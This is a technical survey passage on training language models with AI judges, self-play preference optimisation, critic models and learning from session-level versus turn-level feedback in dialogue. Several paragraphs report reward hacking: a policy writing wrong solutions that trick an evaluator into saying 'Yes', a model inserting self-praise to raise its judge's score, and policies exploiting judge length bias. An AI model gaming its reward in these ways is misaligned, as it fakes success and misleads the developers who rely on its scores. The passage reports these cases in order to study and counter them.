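Some judges have kept improving for several rounds. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the model that sets the tasks and the model that solves them. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, with a gain of 4.77 points on hard pairs and a loss of 0.74 on easy ones. The hard pairs matter more here because a strong policy's responses tend to differ subtly.

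Judges can also learn from pairs in which the better response is known in advance. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a Meta project in which a model writes one good response and one that is deliberately worse, then learns to judge the pair. Over several rounds, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3% without any human preference labels. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports that a judge of image-and-text responses improved over four rounds, though some abilities improved much more than others.

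A judge that makes many errors can still be useful if the policy can't exploit them. In *RLSR* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model graded its own solutions to simple integrals. It rejected about 10% of correct solutions and accepted about 10% of wrong ones, yet the accuracy of its solutions kept rising. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a correct solution received 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favored correct solutions.

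Such a loop fails when the policy finds wrong answers that the judge nearly always accepts. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) continued training long after accuracy had stopped rising. The reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to write incorrect solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes". Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a related failure in systems that repeatedly revise an answer without training, where scores rise but accuracy doesn't.

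*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a cruder exploit. Its model predicts how a computer environment will react to an agent's actions, and it began to insert praise for its own predictions, which raised the judge's score. To counter this, the paper bases part of the reward on fixed rules that no wording can influence.

Developers can detect drift by grading the policy's responses with a second judge that isn't used in training. *Rubric Dropout* does this every 20 training steps and looks for where the two scores diverge. It argues that a judge's fixed bias can't cause this because it shifts the whole curve by a constant. That holds if the judge overrates every response by the same amount, but a judge that consistently favors longer responses will overrate the policy more and more as its responses grow, so the two curves will diverge.

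*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical account of self-rewarding in which the reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own response, rather than a written verdict. If we put this reward into the penalised objective, with the current model as the reference model, the ideal update raises every probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescales them to sum to 1. With $\beta=1$, probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) become (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). The update makes the most likely answer even more likely, which helps only if that answer is good.

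### Biases in the verdicts

Newer language-model judges show much less position bias than those from 2024. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They measured how often a verdict changed when they swapped the two responses, then subtracted how often it changed when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older judges, but at most 6 for any of the newer ones.

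The length bias has partly reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded responses, whereas all five newer judges penalised padding, even in responses they had preferred without it. Padding adds words without content, so this doesn't mean that judges now favour short answers. Training against a judge can still lengthen answers, as it did in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues.

Other cues still influence the newer judges, which changed their verdicts when the better response was given an emotional tone or an invented citation. Some of these changes may be justified, because GPT-4-Turbo may have made the responses less clear when it rewrote them, and an implausible citation is a reason to rate a response lower. Lukassen and colleagues didn't have people check the rewritten pairs.

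The same study tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. They cost about 37 times less than the newer language-model judges, which would help in a loop that needs many thousands of verdicts. But all eight showed position bias, with an excess of up to 24. Averaging over both orders removes this bias but doubles the cost. Several of the cues also moved a typical model's probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without changing its choice. A program that uses the probability as a reward would pass that shift on to the policy.

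Lukassen and colleagues did not test whether judges favour their own writing. This self-preference is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, a model's own text may deserve its higher rating. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that separates bias from quality by using tasks with checkable answers, and other work that finds judges favour models of the same family. Labels alone can also sway judges, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports effects in both directions.

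In a self-rewarding loop, the model wrote all the responses it judges, so a general preference for its own text can't favor one over another. A preference for its most typical style could still favor some responses, and repeated rounds might then narrow the range of what the model writes.

Judges also make errors that look random. *OSReward* (2026), which studied judges of agents that operate computers, found that rerunning the same judge changed 6–9% of its verdicts. Combining several judges had limited benefit. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the agents' attempts, but the judges tended to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote could not reliably pick the correct verdict.

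### Judges trained to reason

Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train judges that reason before they give a verdict. *J1* (2025) does this using only synthetic pairs of responses, and outperforms the baselines in its comparison. To reduce position bias, it rewards the judge for giving consistent verdicts when the two responses are swapped. It also uses pairwise labels alone to train a judge that scores each response separately. *JudgeLRM* (2025) reports that small judges trained in a similar way can outperform DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

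A judge can also use tools while it reasons. The judges in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) beat judges that only reason by up to 6.4% when scoring single responses and 7.7% when comparing pairs. At 4 billion parameters, a judge trained only with reinforcement learning did 1.2% better than one first trained to imitate a stronger model.

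These results come from fixed test sets, where no policy is being trained to score well with the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used judges to train policies and rated the results with a stronger judge. Reasoning judges produced much better policies than non-reasoning ones if the reasoning judges had been trained on the stronger judge's written reasoning and reasoned at enough length. But with enough training, even an 8-billion-parameter policy learned to produce patterns that earned high scores from much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. In *OSReward*, it raised the weakest judges' scores by a few points and the best judges' scores by almost nothing.

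### Circular preferences and the preference game

A group can have circular preferences even if each person in it is consistent, and giving each response a single score cannot represent such preferences. Suppose three annotators rank three versions of turn 2 from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

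Suppose annotators prefer version A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times out of three. If a preference model is trained on each pair equally often, its best fit gives all three versions the same score, so it predicts 50% for every comparison instead of 67%. If the dataset contains twice as many comparisons between A and B as between the other pairs, the best scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. A scores highest only because annotators compared it more often with B, the version it beats. A policy trained hard on these scores would almost always write A, even though annotators prefer C to A two times out of three.

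Researchers can instead use the preference probabilities directly and treat training as a game. Two policies each write a response to the same prompt, and each tries to have its response preferred. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither policy could do better by changing its behaviour alone:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

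In the example, a policy that always writes A loses to one that always writes C. A policy that writes each version a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any opponent, so this equal mix is the equilibrium. If one response beats all the others, as the Bradley-Terry model implies whenever one has the highest score, the equilibrium is to write that response every time. When the preferences have an order, the game therefore has the same solution as maximizing a scalar reward without a divergence penalty.

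### Self-play preference optimisation

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, approximate this equilibrium by letting a model compete with its previous version. Their method, SPPO, makes a response more probable in proportion to how often it beats the current policy's other responses:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)},$$

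where $P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)$ is the average chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\pi_t$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose the policy writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against this mix, A wins 50% of comparisons, B 43% and C 57%. With $\eta=1$, the update changes the probabilities to about 59.9%, 18.7% and 21.4%. C gains because the policy writes A so often. Once C becomes common, B will start to gain, and later A will gain again.

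Wu and colleagues proved that the average of the policies over $T$ rounds approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ if $\eta$ shrinks at the same rate. This doesn't guarantee that the last policy, the one developers keep, gets close. In the circular example it never does, because no ideal update reduces the equal mix's divergence from the policy, and the probabilities keep circling around one third.

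To turn the update into a loss, Wu and colleagues took its logarithm and replaced the unknown normalising term with $\eta/2$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\Big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right].$$

SPPO sets a separate target for each response's probability. A response that wins half of its comparisons should keep the same probability, and one that wins more should become more probable. DPO, by contrast, can lower the probability of both the winning and losing responses.

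In the experiments, the policy wrote five responses to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them in pairs to produce the win rates. PairRM reads two responses together instead of scoring each alone, so its preferences can be circular. Training used the highest- and lowest-rated responses. Each of the three rounds used about 20,000 new prompts. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 for models that started from Mistral-7B-Instruct. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser.

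| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 17.11 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 | 2,163 |
| DPO, repeated | 17.11 | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 | 2,189 |
| IPO, repeated | 17.11 | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 | 2,760 |

SPPO beat both alternatives and was the only one to improve in every round. Its lead over DPO is smaller when compared with another team's model, which reached 26.39 after three rounds of DPO, also using PairRM. On six benchmarks with known answers, SPPO's average rose from 65.74 to 66.40, while DPO's fell to 64.52. SPPO also raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.92 to 38.77.

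The experiments don't show that the gains came from handling circular preferences. Wu and colleagues never measured how often PairRM's preferences were circular, and the final result barely changed, at 28.26, when they estimated win rates from only the two selected responses instead of all five. The separate targets for winner and loser may explain more of the improvement.

The settings also differed greatly from those in the theorem. With $\eta=1000$, a response that is certain to beat the other four has an estimated win rate of 0.9, so the loss targets an increase of 400 in its log-probability. A forty-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token has a log-probability of about −4.2, which can rise by at most 4.2. As with SPIN, training must have stopped far short of the ideal update.

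Wu and colleagues also report that PairRM's verdicts had a length bias. When PairRM compared the final models, the IPO model beat the SPPO model, although GPT-4 had rated the IPO model much lower. The researchers think the IPO model had exploited PairRM by writing longer responses. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that the preference probabilities are also poorly calibrated. Its later variant of SPPO adjusts the target according to how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning.

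### What the loops need in place of human labels

None of these loops uses new human labels, but most depend on earlier human judgements. The judge in the self-rewarding experiment learned from human rankings, and PairRM learned from datasets of human preferences. The judge that graded its own answers to integrals had no human labels for the task, but whether such an answer is correct depends little on preference.

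Every loop needs a judgment of each response it trains on. Yuan and colleagues collected 12 scores per prompt, three for each of four responses, and SPPO's five responses per prompt form ten pairs. If a developer ran SPPO on each turn of the grinder conversation, the policy would generate 30 responses and the preference model would compare 60 pairs, but the customer's session score of 4 would not be used.

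### Critic models that reward parts of a response

A judge can also give feedback on parts of a response. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) adds a second language model, the critic, to ordinary reinforcement learning. A reward model or classifier still scores each finished response. The critic receives the text, a description of the task and three worked examples, and identifies the passages that are good or bad. A program then gives every token in those passages an extra reward of +1 or −1, multiplied by a small weight.

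In one task, GPT-2 was the policy and GPT-3.5 the critic, and the policy had to continue the opening of a text in a positive tone. The weight was 0.2, so each token in a gloomy phrase lost 0.2 in reward and each token in a cheerful one gained 0.2. After negative openings, GPT-2's continuations were positive 59% of the time when it was trained with the critic, compared with 43% when it was trained by reinforcement learning without the critic.

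The researchers also trained models to avoid toxic language. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 4.4% to 0.7% with the critic. When Llama 2 served as both policy and critic, the chance fell from 12.5% to 3.7%. In a third task, five human raters compared 200 summaries and preferred those from the version with a critic, especially for factual accuracy.

The benefit of the extra rewards depended on their location. When Cao and colleagues gave them to about the same proportion of tokens, chosen at random, learning did not improve. The policy also learned more with the critic than without it for the same total computation, including the critic's own.

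These tasks were fairly easy for a critic, because an insult or a gloomy phrase is visible in the text. The critic also stayed frozen, and Cao and colleagues expected that an improving policy would become harder for it to assess. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) extended the idea by having a model judge each step of its own mathematical reasoning and train on those judgements.

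## Do these methods need feedback on every turn?

The claim that these methods need feedback on every turn comes from one sentence in the literature review of *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*. It describes SPIN and compositional preference models as methods that use a language model to rank or evaluate outputs, "requiring dense or per-turn supervision". The paper's experiments don't test this claim, because they compare ways of dividing a session score among turns and include neither method. The claim has to be checked against how the methods work and what data they use.

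The reasoning behind the claim seems to be this:

1. Each method scores one response in its context.
2. To fit such a scorer, developers need labels for single responses.
3. Many recorded conversations carry only a session score.
4. Developers therefore can't fit these methods to such conversations directly.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) put the conclusion more cautiously in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, writing that current methods "generally require local, turn-level signals" and so can't use session scores directly. In both papers, "local" and "dense" refer to turns within a session. None of the methods needs labels for anything smaller than a response.

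### What recorded conversations contain

Both papers use a collection of video calls that Reece, Cooney and colleagues (2023) describe in *The CANDOR corpus*. They paired strangers online and asked them to talk for at least 25 minutes about whatever they liked. They recorded about 2,000 conversations during 2020 and kept 1,656, which averaged 31.3 minutes. The participants answered surveys before and after the call. O’Nell, Sanchez and Finn (2026), in *Pink noise in dyads’ semantic similarity trajectories predicts conversation enjoyment*, count 205 survey items with numerical answers, on subjects from enjoyment to the partner's personality. All this feedback describes people and whole conversations, not single turns.

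Reece and colleagues report an average of 159.4 turns per conversation, or about 264,000 in total, but the true number is probably twice as high. O'Nell and colleagues counted 320.2 turns per conversation in transcripts split by the same rule. With a finer rule, Reece and colleagues report 440.7 turns per conversation, averaging 2.22 seconds each, which add up to only 16 minutes, about half of an average call. Both discrepancies make sense if the published averages count only one speaker's turns. The corpus would then contain about 530,000 turns, and each participant's rating would cover about 159 turns by their partner.

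The count also depends on what a turn is. In a text chat, a turn ends when someone presses "send", but speech has no such marker. Under the finer rule, which Reece and colleagues call Audiophile, a turn ends whenever the other person speaks, even if they only say "yeah". Under Cliffhanger, the rule that gives 159.4 turns, a turn doesn't end until the speaker has finished the sentence. The median turn has two words under Audiophile and nine under Cliffhanger. With Cliffhanger, people who took longer turns enjoyed the conversation more, but with Audiophile this link was not statistically significant. Anyone labeling the turns of a spoken conversation has to choose a rule first, and the choice can change the results.

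Session scores also reflect things that happened before the first turn. Participants rated their mood at 6.12 on average just before the call and 7.32 just after it, so much of the later figure was already there before anyone spoke. The session score in both papers comes from a survey item about feelings during the whole conversation, but someone who arrives in a good mood will probably rate that higher too.

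Go and colleagues trained their models on HH-RLHF and SHP, which contain comparisons between two replies to the same message. SPIN's targets came from UltraChat, which contains about 1.4 million generated dialogues and no ratings.

Researchers can also collect dense ratings and session ratings for the same conversation. In *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, pairs of people talked for ten minutes and then rated the conversation as a whole. They then watched the recording and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment. A computer recorded the slider's position every 100 milliseconds, or about 6,000 times per person. This method requires people to review their whole conversation, which few customers of a support bot would agree to do.

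Many conversations have only a score for the whole session, and some have no score at all. But developers may not need labels for individual responses.

### The labels that each method needs

The table shows what developers need in order to fit each method, and whether they can find it in an ordinary transcript.

| Method | What developers need | Does a transcript contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference model or DPO | Comparisons of two responses to the same context | No, it has one response per context |
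| Compositional preference model | The same comparisons, but only to fit 14 weights | No |
| SPIN | One target response per context | Yes, at every turn |
| Prompted judge | No labels, except to check the judge | Not applicable |

The claim fits preference models best, but even their comparisons don't have to come from the conversations the policy will train on. A developer can fit a preference model to HH-RLHF and then use it to score all six turns of the grinder conversation, although nobody has labelled any of them. However, the model's scores reflect the preferences of the people who made the comparisons. If a grinder company's customers care more about speed than those people did, the scores won't account for it.

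Compositional preference models need even fewer labels, because Go and colleagues used comparisons only to fit the feature weights. A developer who chose the weights by hand would need no comparisons.

A prompted judge can score every turn of a transcript straight away, and a sample of human labels is enough to check its scores. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* relies on the same ability when it uses a language model to divide each session score among the turns without any turn labels.

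### SPIN imitates good and bad sessions alike

SPIN needs no ratings, and all six of the assistant's turns in the grinder conversation could serve as target responses. A developer could run SPIN on every transcript in an archive, whether or not the customers had answered a survey.

SPIN treats all of these targets as good. Chen and colleagues assume a high-quality dataset. If the archive contains bad sessions, a model that matches the target distribution will reproduce them at the same rate.

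Suppose many customers report a cracked lid. The assistant offers a new lid in 40% of these sessions and a refund in the other 60%. Customers offered a lid give a high score 80% of the time, and those offered a refund do so 30% of the time. Training with SPIN on the whole archive would push the model toward offering a lid 40% of the time, because the loss doesn't use the survey scores.

A developer could bring them in by keeping only the sessions with high scores. Bayes' rule gives the share of each response $a$ among these sessions:

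$$P(a\mid s,\text{high})=P(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{high}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{high}\mid s)}.$$

Half of all sessions get a high score (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5), so the share of lid offers rises to 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 64%. The better response is now more common in the target distribution, although nobody has labelled a turn, because sessions with a better turn are more likely to be kept. But this selection is crude. If a score of 4 counts as high, the grinder conversation stays in the dataset, including its unhelpful second turn. Good turns from low-rated sessions are lost.

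SPIN also needs targets that are better than what the model already writes, and recorded conversations don't always provide them. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* had raters judge replies from several models and the original human replies on 150 samples from CANDOR. They found 78.7% of the human replies sensible, compared with 94.3% of the replies from Llama 2 without further training. They also credited Llama 2 more often with creating a connection (20.7% against 6.3%). Transcribed speech looks clumsy, which may explain part of the gap, but SPIN would still train the model towards replies that these raters liked less.

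The definition of a turn makes this worse. Under the Audiophile rule, at least half of the turns are at most two words long. SPIN would treat a recorded "yeah" as better than anything the model wrote in its place.

### Many ways to divide one score

Developers who want to learn from session scores can try to divide each score among the turns. Lee and colleagues did this in 2024 with a reward function whose values should add up to the session score $R$. For a session of $T$ turns, the loss is

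$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(R-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\right].$$

If a session has three turns and a score of 6, the rewards (2, 2, 2), (6, 0, 0) and (10, −7, 3) all add up to 6 and give a loss of zero. They imply different things about which turns were good, and the session score can't be used to choose between them. With one equation and three unknowns, two of the rewards can take any value. For a CANDOR rating that covers 159 turns, 158 of the rewards can.

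A low value of this loss therefore doesn't show that the right turns received the credit. Both papers use it to evaluate their reward functions, along with a second measure based on the listener's facial expressions.

Whether the division of reward among turns matters depends on how developers use it. If they train the policy to maximise the total reward of whole sessions, every division that gives each possible session the right total leads to the same best policy. In both papers, however, the policy writes a single turn for a recorded context and receives the reward for that turn only, so a reward function that puts all the credit on the opening turn does little to improve the policy's other turns.

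### What more sessions can settle

With many sessions, the data can determine the division if the reward function has to treat similar turns alike. Suppose that a turn's reward depends only on whether it solves a problem ($p$), asks a question ($q$) or apologises ($a$), and that three sessions have these invented scores:

| Session | Equation |
|---|---|
| One solution, one question, one apology; score 6 | $p+q+a=6$ |
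| Two solutions, one question; score 12 | $2p+q=12$ |
| One solution, two apologies; score 3 | $p+2a=3$ |

The only solution is $p=5$, $q=2$ and $a=-1$, so the three turns of the session that scored 6 get 5, 2 and −1. This rules out both (2, 2, 2) and (6, 0, 0).

This works only if the sessions contain different mixtures of turns. If every session had one turn of each kind, every equation would have $p+q+a$ on its left-hand side, and more sessions would not help. Nearly all real support conversations have one greeting and one farewell, so it is hard to separate the value of a greeting from the mood customers arrive in.

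Compositional preference models would suit this approach. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, so the total reward of a session is a weighted sum of feature totals:

$$R\approx b+\sum_c \lambda_c\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_c(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

As before, $r_c$ is the rating on feature $c$ and $\lambda_c$ is its weight, while $b$ accounts for the part of the session score that the turns didn't cause. A developer could have every turn rated on the 14 features, add up each feature's ratings over each session, and fit the weights by ordinary regression on the session scores. The same weights could then be used to score single turns. Go and colleagues used a different loss and did not try this one. The weights would also be hard to estimate precisely, because most of the features rise and fall together. But in principle this method could fit a turn-level scorer without any turn-level labels, which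 contradicts the second step of the argument.

A large neural network can fit the session scores in many more ways, because its input includes the whole conversation so far and it can give the same words different rewards depending on what came before. The rewards add up to the session score if each one is the amount its turn adds to a running total, which can be anything a program computes from the text up to that turn, as long as it ends at the session score. For the session that scored 6, the running totals 2, 4, 6 give the rewards (2, 2, 2), while 6, 6, 6 gives (6, 0, 0) and 0, 0, 6 gives (0, 0, 6). More sessions help the network predict the final score, but they can't show which running total is right. The choice among them depends on the network's design and training, or on extra information about the turns.

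Forcing the network to treat similar turns alike would remove this freedom, but it would also ignore how turns work together. O'Nell and colleagues measured how close in meaning neighbouring turns in CANDOR were. In conversations that people enjoyed more, partners tended to stay on a theme for a while, drift apart and then come together again. This pattern became weaker when the researchers shuffled the turns. The correlation with enjoyment was only 0.11, so this is weak evidence against adding up separate scores, but it suggests that people's enjoyment depends partly on the order of the turns.

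### Three meanings of a turn label

Even if someone could label every turn, they would still have to decide what the labels should measure. A label can record how good a turn looks at the time, how much of the final score should be credited to it, or how much it changed the expected final score. These measures can differ sharply when a turn makes things worse at first but helps later.

Suppose a customer writes that her grinder won't start. The assistant can guess what is wrong, or it can ask whether the motor hums. A guess is right one time in four. The customer scores the session 5 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong, so guessing averages 2. The question irritates her, but her reply always lets the assistant find the fault, and she scores the session 4. If the assistant asks in half of the sessions and guesses in the rest, the expected score at the start of a session is 3.

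The table shows possible labels for a session in which the assistant asked. The column for shares gives two ways to divide the score.

| Turn | How good it looks at the time | Share of the final score | Change in the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the motor | −1 | 0 or 2 | +1 |
| Repair instructions | +1 | 4 or 2 | 0 |
| Farewell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 4 | +1 |

An annotator who reads only as far as the assistant's question may well rate it below a confident guess. Training with a preference model fitted to such comparisons would lead the assistant to guess every time, which would lower the average score from 3 to 2. An annotator who thinks ahead could avoid this mistake, as could a judge whose prompt mentions later turns, but a reward based on the customer's face at that moment could not. The slider ratings of felt connection have a similar limit because they record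 how people felt during a turn, not what the turn made possible later.

The shares have to add up to 4, but the conversation doesn't determine how large each one should be. One person might give all the credit to the repair instructions, because they solved the problem. Another might split it equally, because the instructions depended on the answer to the question. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* uses a language model to produce labels of this kind.

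Shares can mislead training even when they add up exactly to the final score. When the assistant guesses, the guess gets the whole score, which is 2 on average. Asking a question first leads to a final score of 4, but if the question's share is 0, the policy will learn to guess. If its share is 2, asking and guessing look equally good.

The change in the expected score does favour the question. Asking raises the expected score from 3 to 4, while guessing lowers it to 2. The repair instructions get 0 even though they solve the problem, because in this example the assistant always finds the fault once it has asked, so the score of 4 was already certain. As with DPO's token scores, the changes add up to the final score minus the expected score at the start, although in real conversations part of that difference would come from luck in the customer's replies.

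Labels of this kind are the most useful for training one turn at a time, but the hardest to obtain. Nobody can determine them from a transcript alone, because they depend on what would have happened in other sessions. They also depend on how well the assistant uses the customers' answers. Suppose it misunderstood half the answers and got a score of 1 in those sessions. The expected score would be 2.25 at the start and 2.5 after the question. In a session that still ended with a 4, the question would get only +0.25 and the repair instructions +1.5. As the assistant improves, the same question becomes more valuable, so old labels go out of date.

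### The version of the claim that holds

These methods don't need someone to label every turn of the conversations used for training. SPIN can use unrated transcripts, a judge can score turns without labels, and a preference model can learn from comparisons made elsewhere. However, as published, neither SPIN nor compositional preference models can use a score for a whole session in their loss. To learn from such scores, developers have to add something, such as a rule for selecting sessions, an assumption about how scores divide among turns, or a training method that works on whole sessions.

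Developers could also ignore the session scores and rely on a judge, which would be reasonable if the judge rated turns by what customers value. In CANDOR, the session score records how a person felt during a video call, and some of what shaped that feeling, such as tone of voice, is missing from the transcript. A judge that reads only the text could miss these influences even if it rated every turn. The session score reflects them, but it is a single number covering about 159 turns.

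## How much harder it is to learn from one final score

A session score is a form of outcome supervision, which gives a whole sequence of steps one label at the end. Process supervision labels each step separately. Researchers mostly use these terms for written solutions to maths problems, where a step is a line of reasoning, but a turn in a conversation can also be a step.

For a session with 80 assistant turns, process supervision provides 80 scores and outcome supervision provides only one. With enough varied sessions, we can still learn from the final scores which sorts of turns go with high scores. The important question is how many more sessions that takes than scoring every turn.

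### A worked example with 80 turns

Suppose that a turn's reward is a weighted sum of a few features $x_t$, such as whether the turn solves a problem, with the same weights $w$ at every turn. The features vary independently from turn to turn and average zero. A turn label $y_t$ and a session score $R$ are then

$$y_t=w\cdot x_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad R=\sum_{t=1}^{80}y_t=w\cdot\sum_{t=1}^{80}x_t+\sum_{t=1}^{80}\varepsilon_t,$$

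where the noise terms $\varepsilon_t$ are independent and equally large on average.

The total reward of 80 independent turns has 80 times the variance of one turn's reward, which makes the effect of the weights easier to see, but the noise also has 80 times the variance. These effects cancel, so one session score carries about as much information about the weights as one turn label. Labelling all 80 turns gives 80 times as much. A developer would need 80,000 sessions with only a final score to learn the weights as precisely as from 1,000 sessions with a label on every turn.

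Labeling blocks of turns falls between labeling every turn and scoring only the whole session. Eight labels, each covering ten turns, are as useful as eight session scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies this kind of feedback for more general problems.

The factor of 80 depends on where the noise comes from. So far, every turn has added its own noise, but noise could instead enter only once, when the customer fills in the survey. The table compares three cases that use the same turn labels.

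| How the session score arises | Turn labels it is worth | Advantage of labelling all 80 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the turn rewards, each with its own noise | 1 | 80 times |
| Exact sum of the turn rewards, plus one error the size of a turn label's | 80 | None |
| Exact average of the turn rewards, plus one error the size of a turn label's | 1/80 | 6,400 times |

Treating the final score as the average of the turns' scores plus a single error is probably closest to a real survey. Customers answer on a scale from 1 to 5 however long the conversation was. One good turn in 80 hardly changes the answer, but a careless click changes it as much as it would after a short chat.

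A customer's mood also applies to the whole session, but it affects every turn. Suppose it shifts all 80 turn labels by the same amount, and the shift is typically half as large as the noise in a single label. Comparing turns within a session cancels the shift, whereas a session score that sums the labels includes it 80 times. Labelling every turn then gives about 1,660 times as much information as the session score.

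### The theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie

A model with a few weights is an easy case. For more flexible reward functions, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, using outcome supervision instead of process supervision multiplies the number of sessions needed by at most a fixed power of the number of steps, rather than an exponential factor.

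Their method fits a reward function on half of the sessions so that its values add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals, using the same squared loss that Lee and colleagues used for dialogue. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can train on the completed data.

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true expected total reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected total under the fitted function. For $n$ sessions of $T$ steps, with totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

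$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which has to include the true one.

$C(\pi)$ measures coverage, or how well the recorded data represent what the new policy will do. It is the largest ratio, across all combinations of a state and an action, of how often the new policy produces the combination to how often the recorded policy did. If the recorded policy chose between two actions at random and the new one always picks the same action, the ratio is 2.

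One can also compute the ratio for whole sessions. With two possible actions at each of 80 steps, the new policy's sequence of choices had a chance of $2^{-80}$ in the recorded data, so the ratio is about $10^{24}$. Earlier analyses relied on this ratio because a function fitted to totals is only known to be accurate for sessions like the recorded ones. Jia and colleagues replaced the whole-session ratio with the much smaller ratio for single steps.

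The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. A fitted reward function might overestimate rewards early in a session, underestimate them later, and still get the total right. But suppose many recorded sessions pass through the same state, and what happens next depends only on this state. Every kind of beginning then occurs with every kind of ending. If the accumulated errors of the beginnings varied widely, some combinations would have large total errors, and the regression would have corrected them. So the error accumulated before a common state must be nearly the same in almost all sessions, and so must the error after it. States where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most $C(\pi)$ times as often. In most of the new policy's sessions, the errors therefore stay bounded from one state to the next, and the total is nearly right.

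The rewards for single steps can still be wrong, since many ways of dividing the reward among steps give the same totals. The theorem therefore supports training a policy on the total reward of whole sessions, but not training it on one turn at a time, which is what Lee and colleagues did.

A bound that grows as a fixed power can still be large. With 80 steps, a coverage ratio of 2 and an allowed error of 0.1, the formula gives about 100 million sessions, leaving out the constant and the logarithmic factor, while CANDOR has 1,656. This is a worst-case guarantee, and easier problems need far less data, but the theorem doesn't show that session scores are nearly as useful as turn labels in practice.

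### Advantages as step rewards

Developers can also obtain step rewards by trying out continuations. A program runs some policy $\mu$ from a given state to the end of the task many times and averages the final scores. An action's advantage, the change it makes in the expected score, is the average after the action minus the average before it.

Jia and colleagues proved that the advantages of any policy $\mu$ can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. When a new policy $\pi$ runs for a whole session, these advantages add up on average to $J(\pi)-J(\mu)$, where $J$ is a policy's expected score. Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, the policy with the largest average sum also has the highest expected score.

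Some developers instead use the expected reward from the current step onwards, called the Q-function. This can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose an assistant can solve a problem in its first turn for a reward of 1, or ask a needless question first and solve it in its second turn for a reward of 0.8. With the Q-function as the reward, solving the problem at once earns a total of 1. Asking the question earns 0.8, because that reward is still to come, and the solution then earns another 0.8. Training would therefore favour the longer conversation, which earns 1.6 in total. If $\mu$ chooses each option half the time, its average is 0.9, so the advantage is +0.1 for solving the problem at once and −0.1 for asking the question, which ranks the options correctly.

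### Results that find a larger gap

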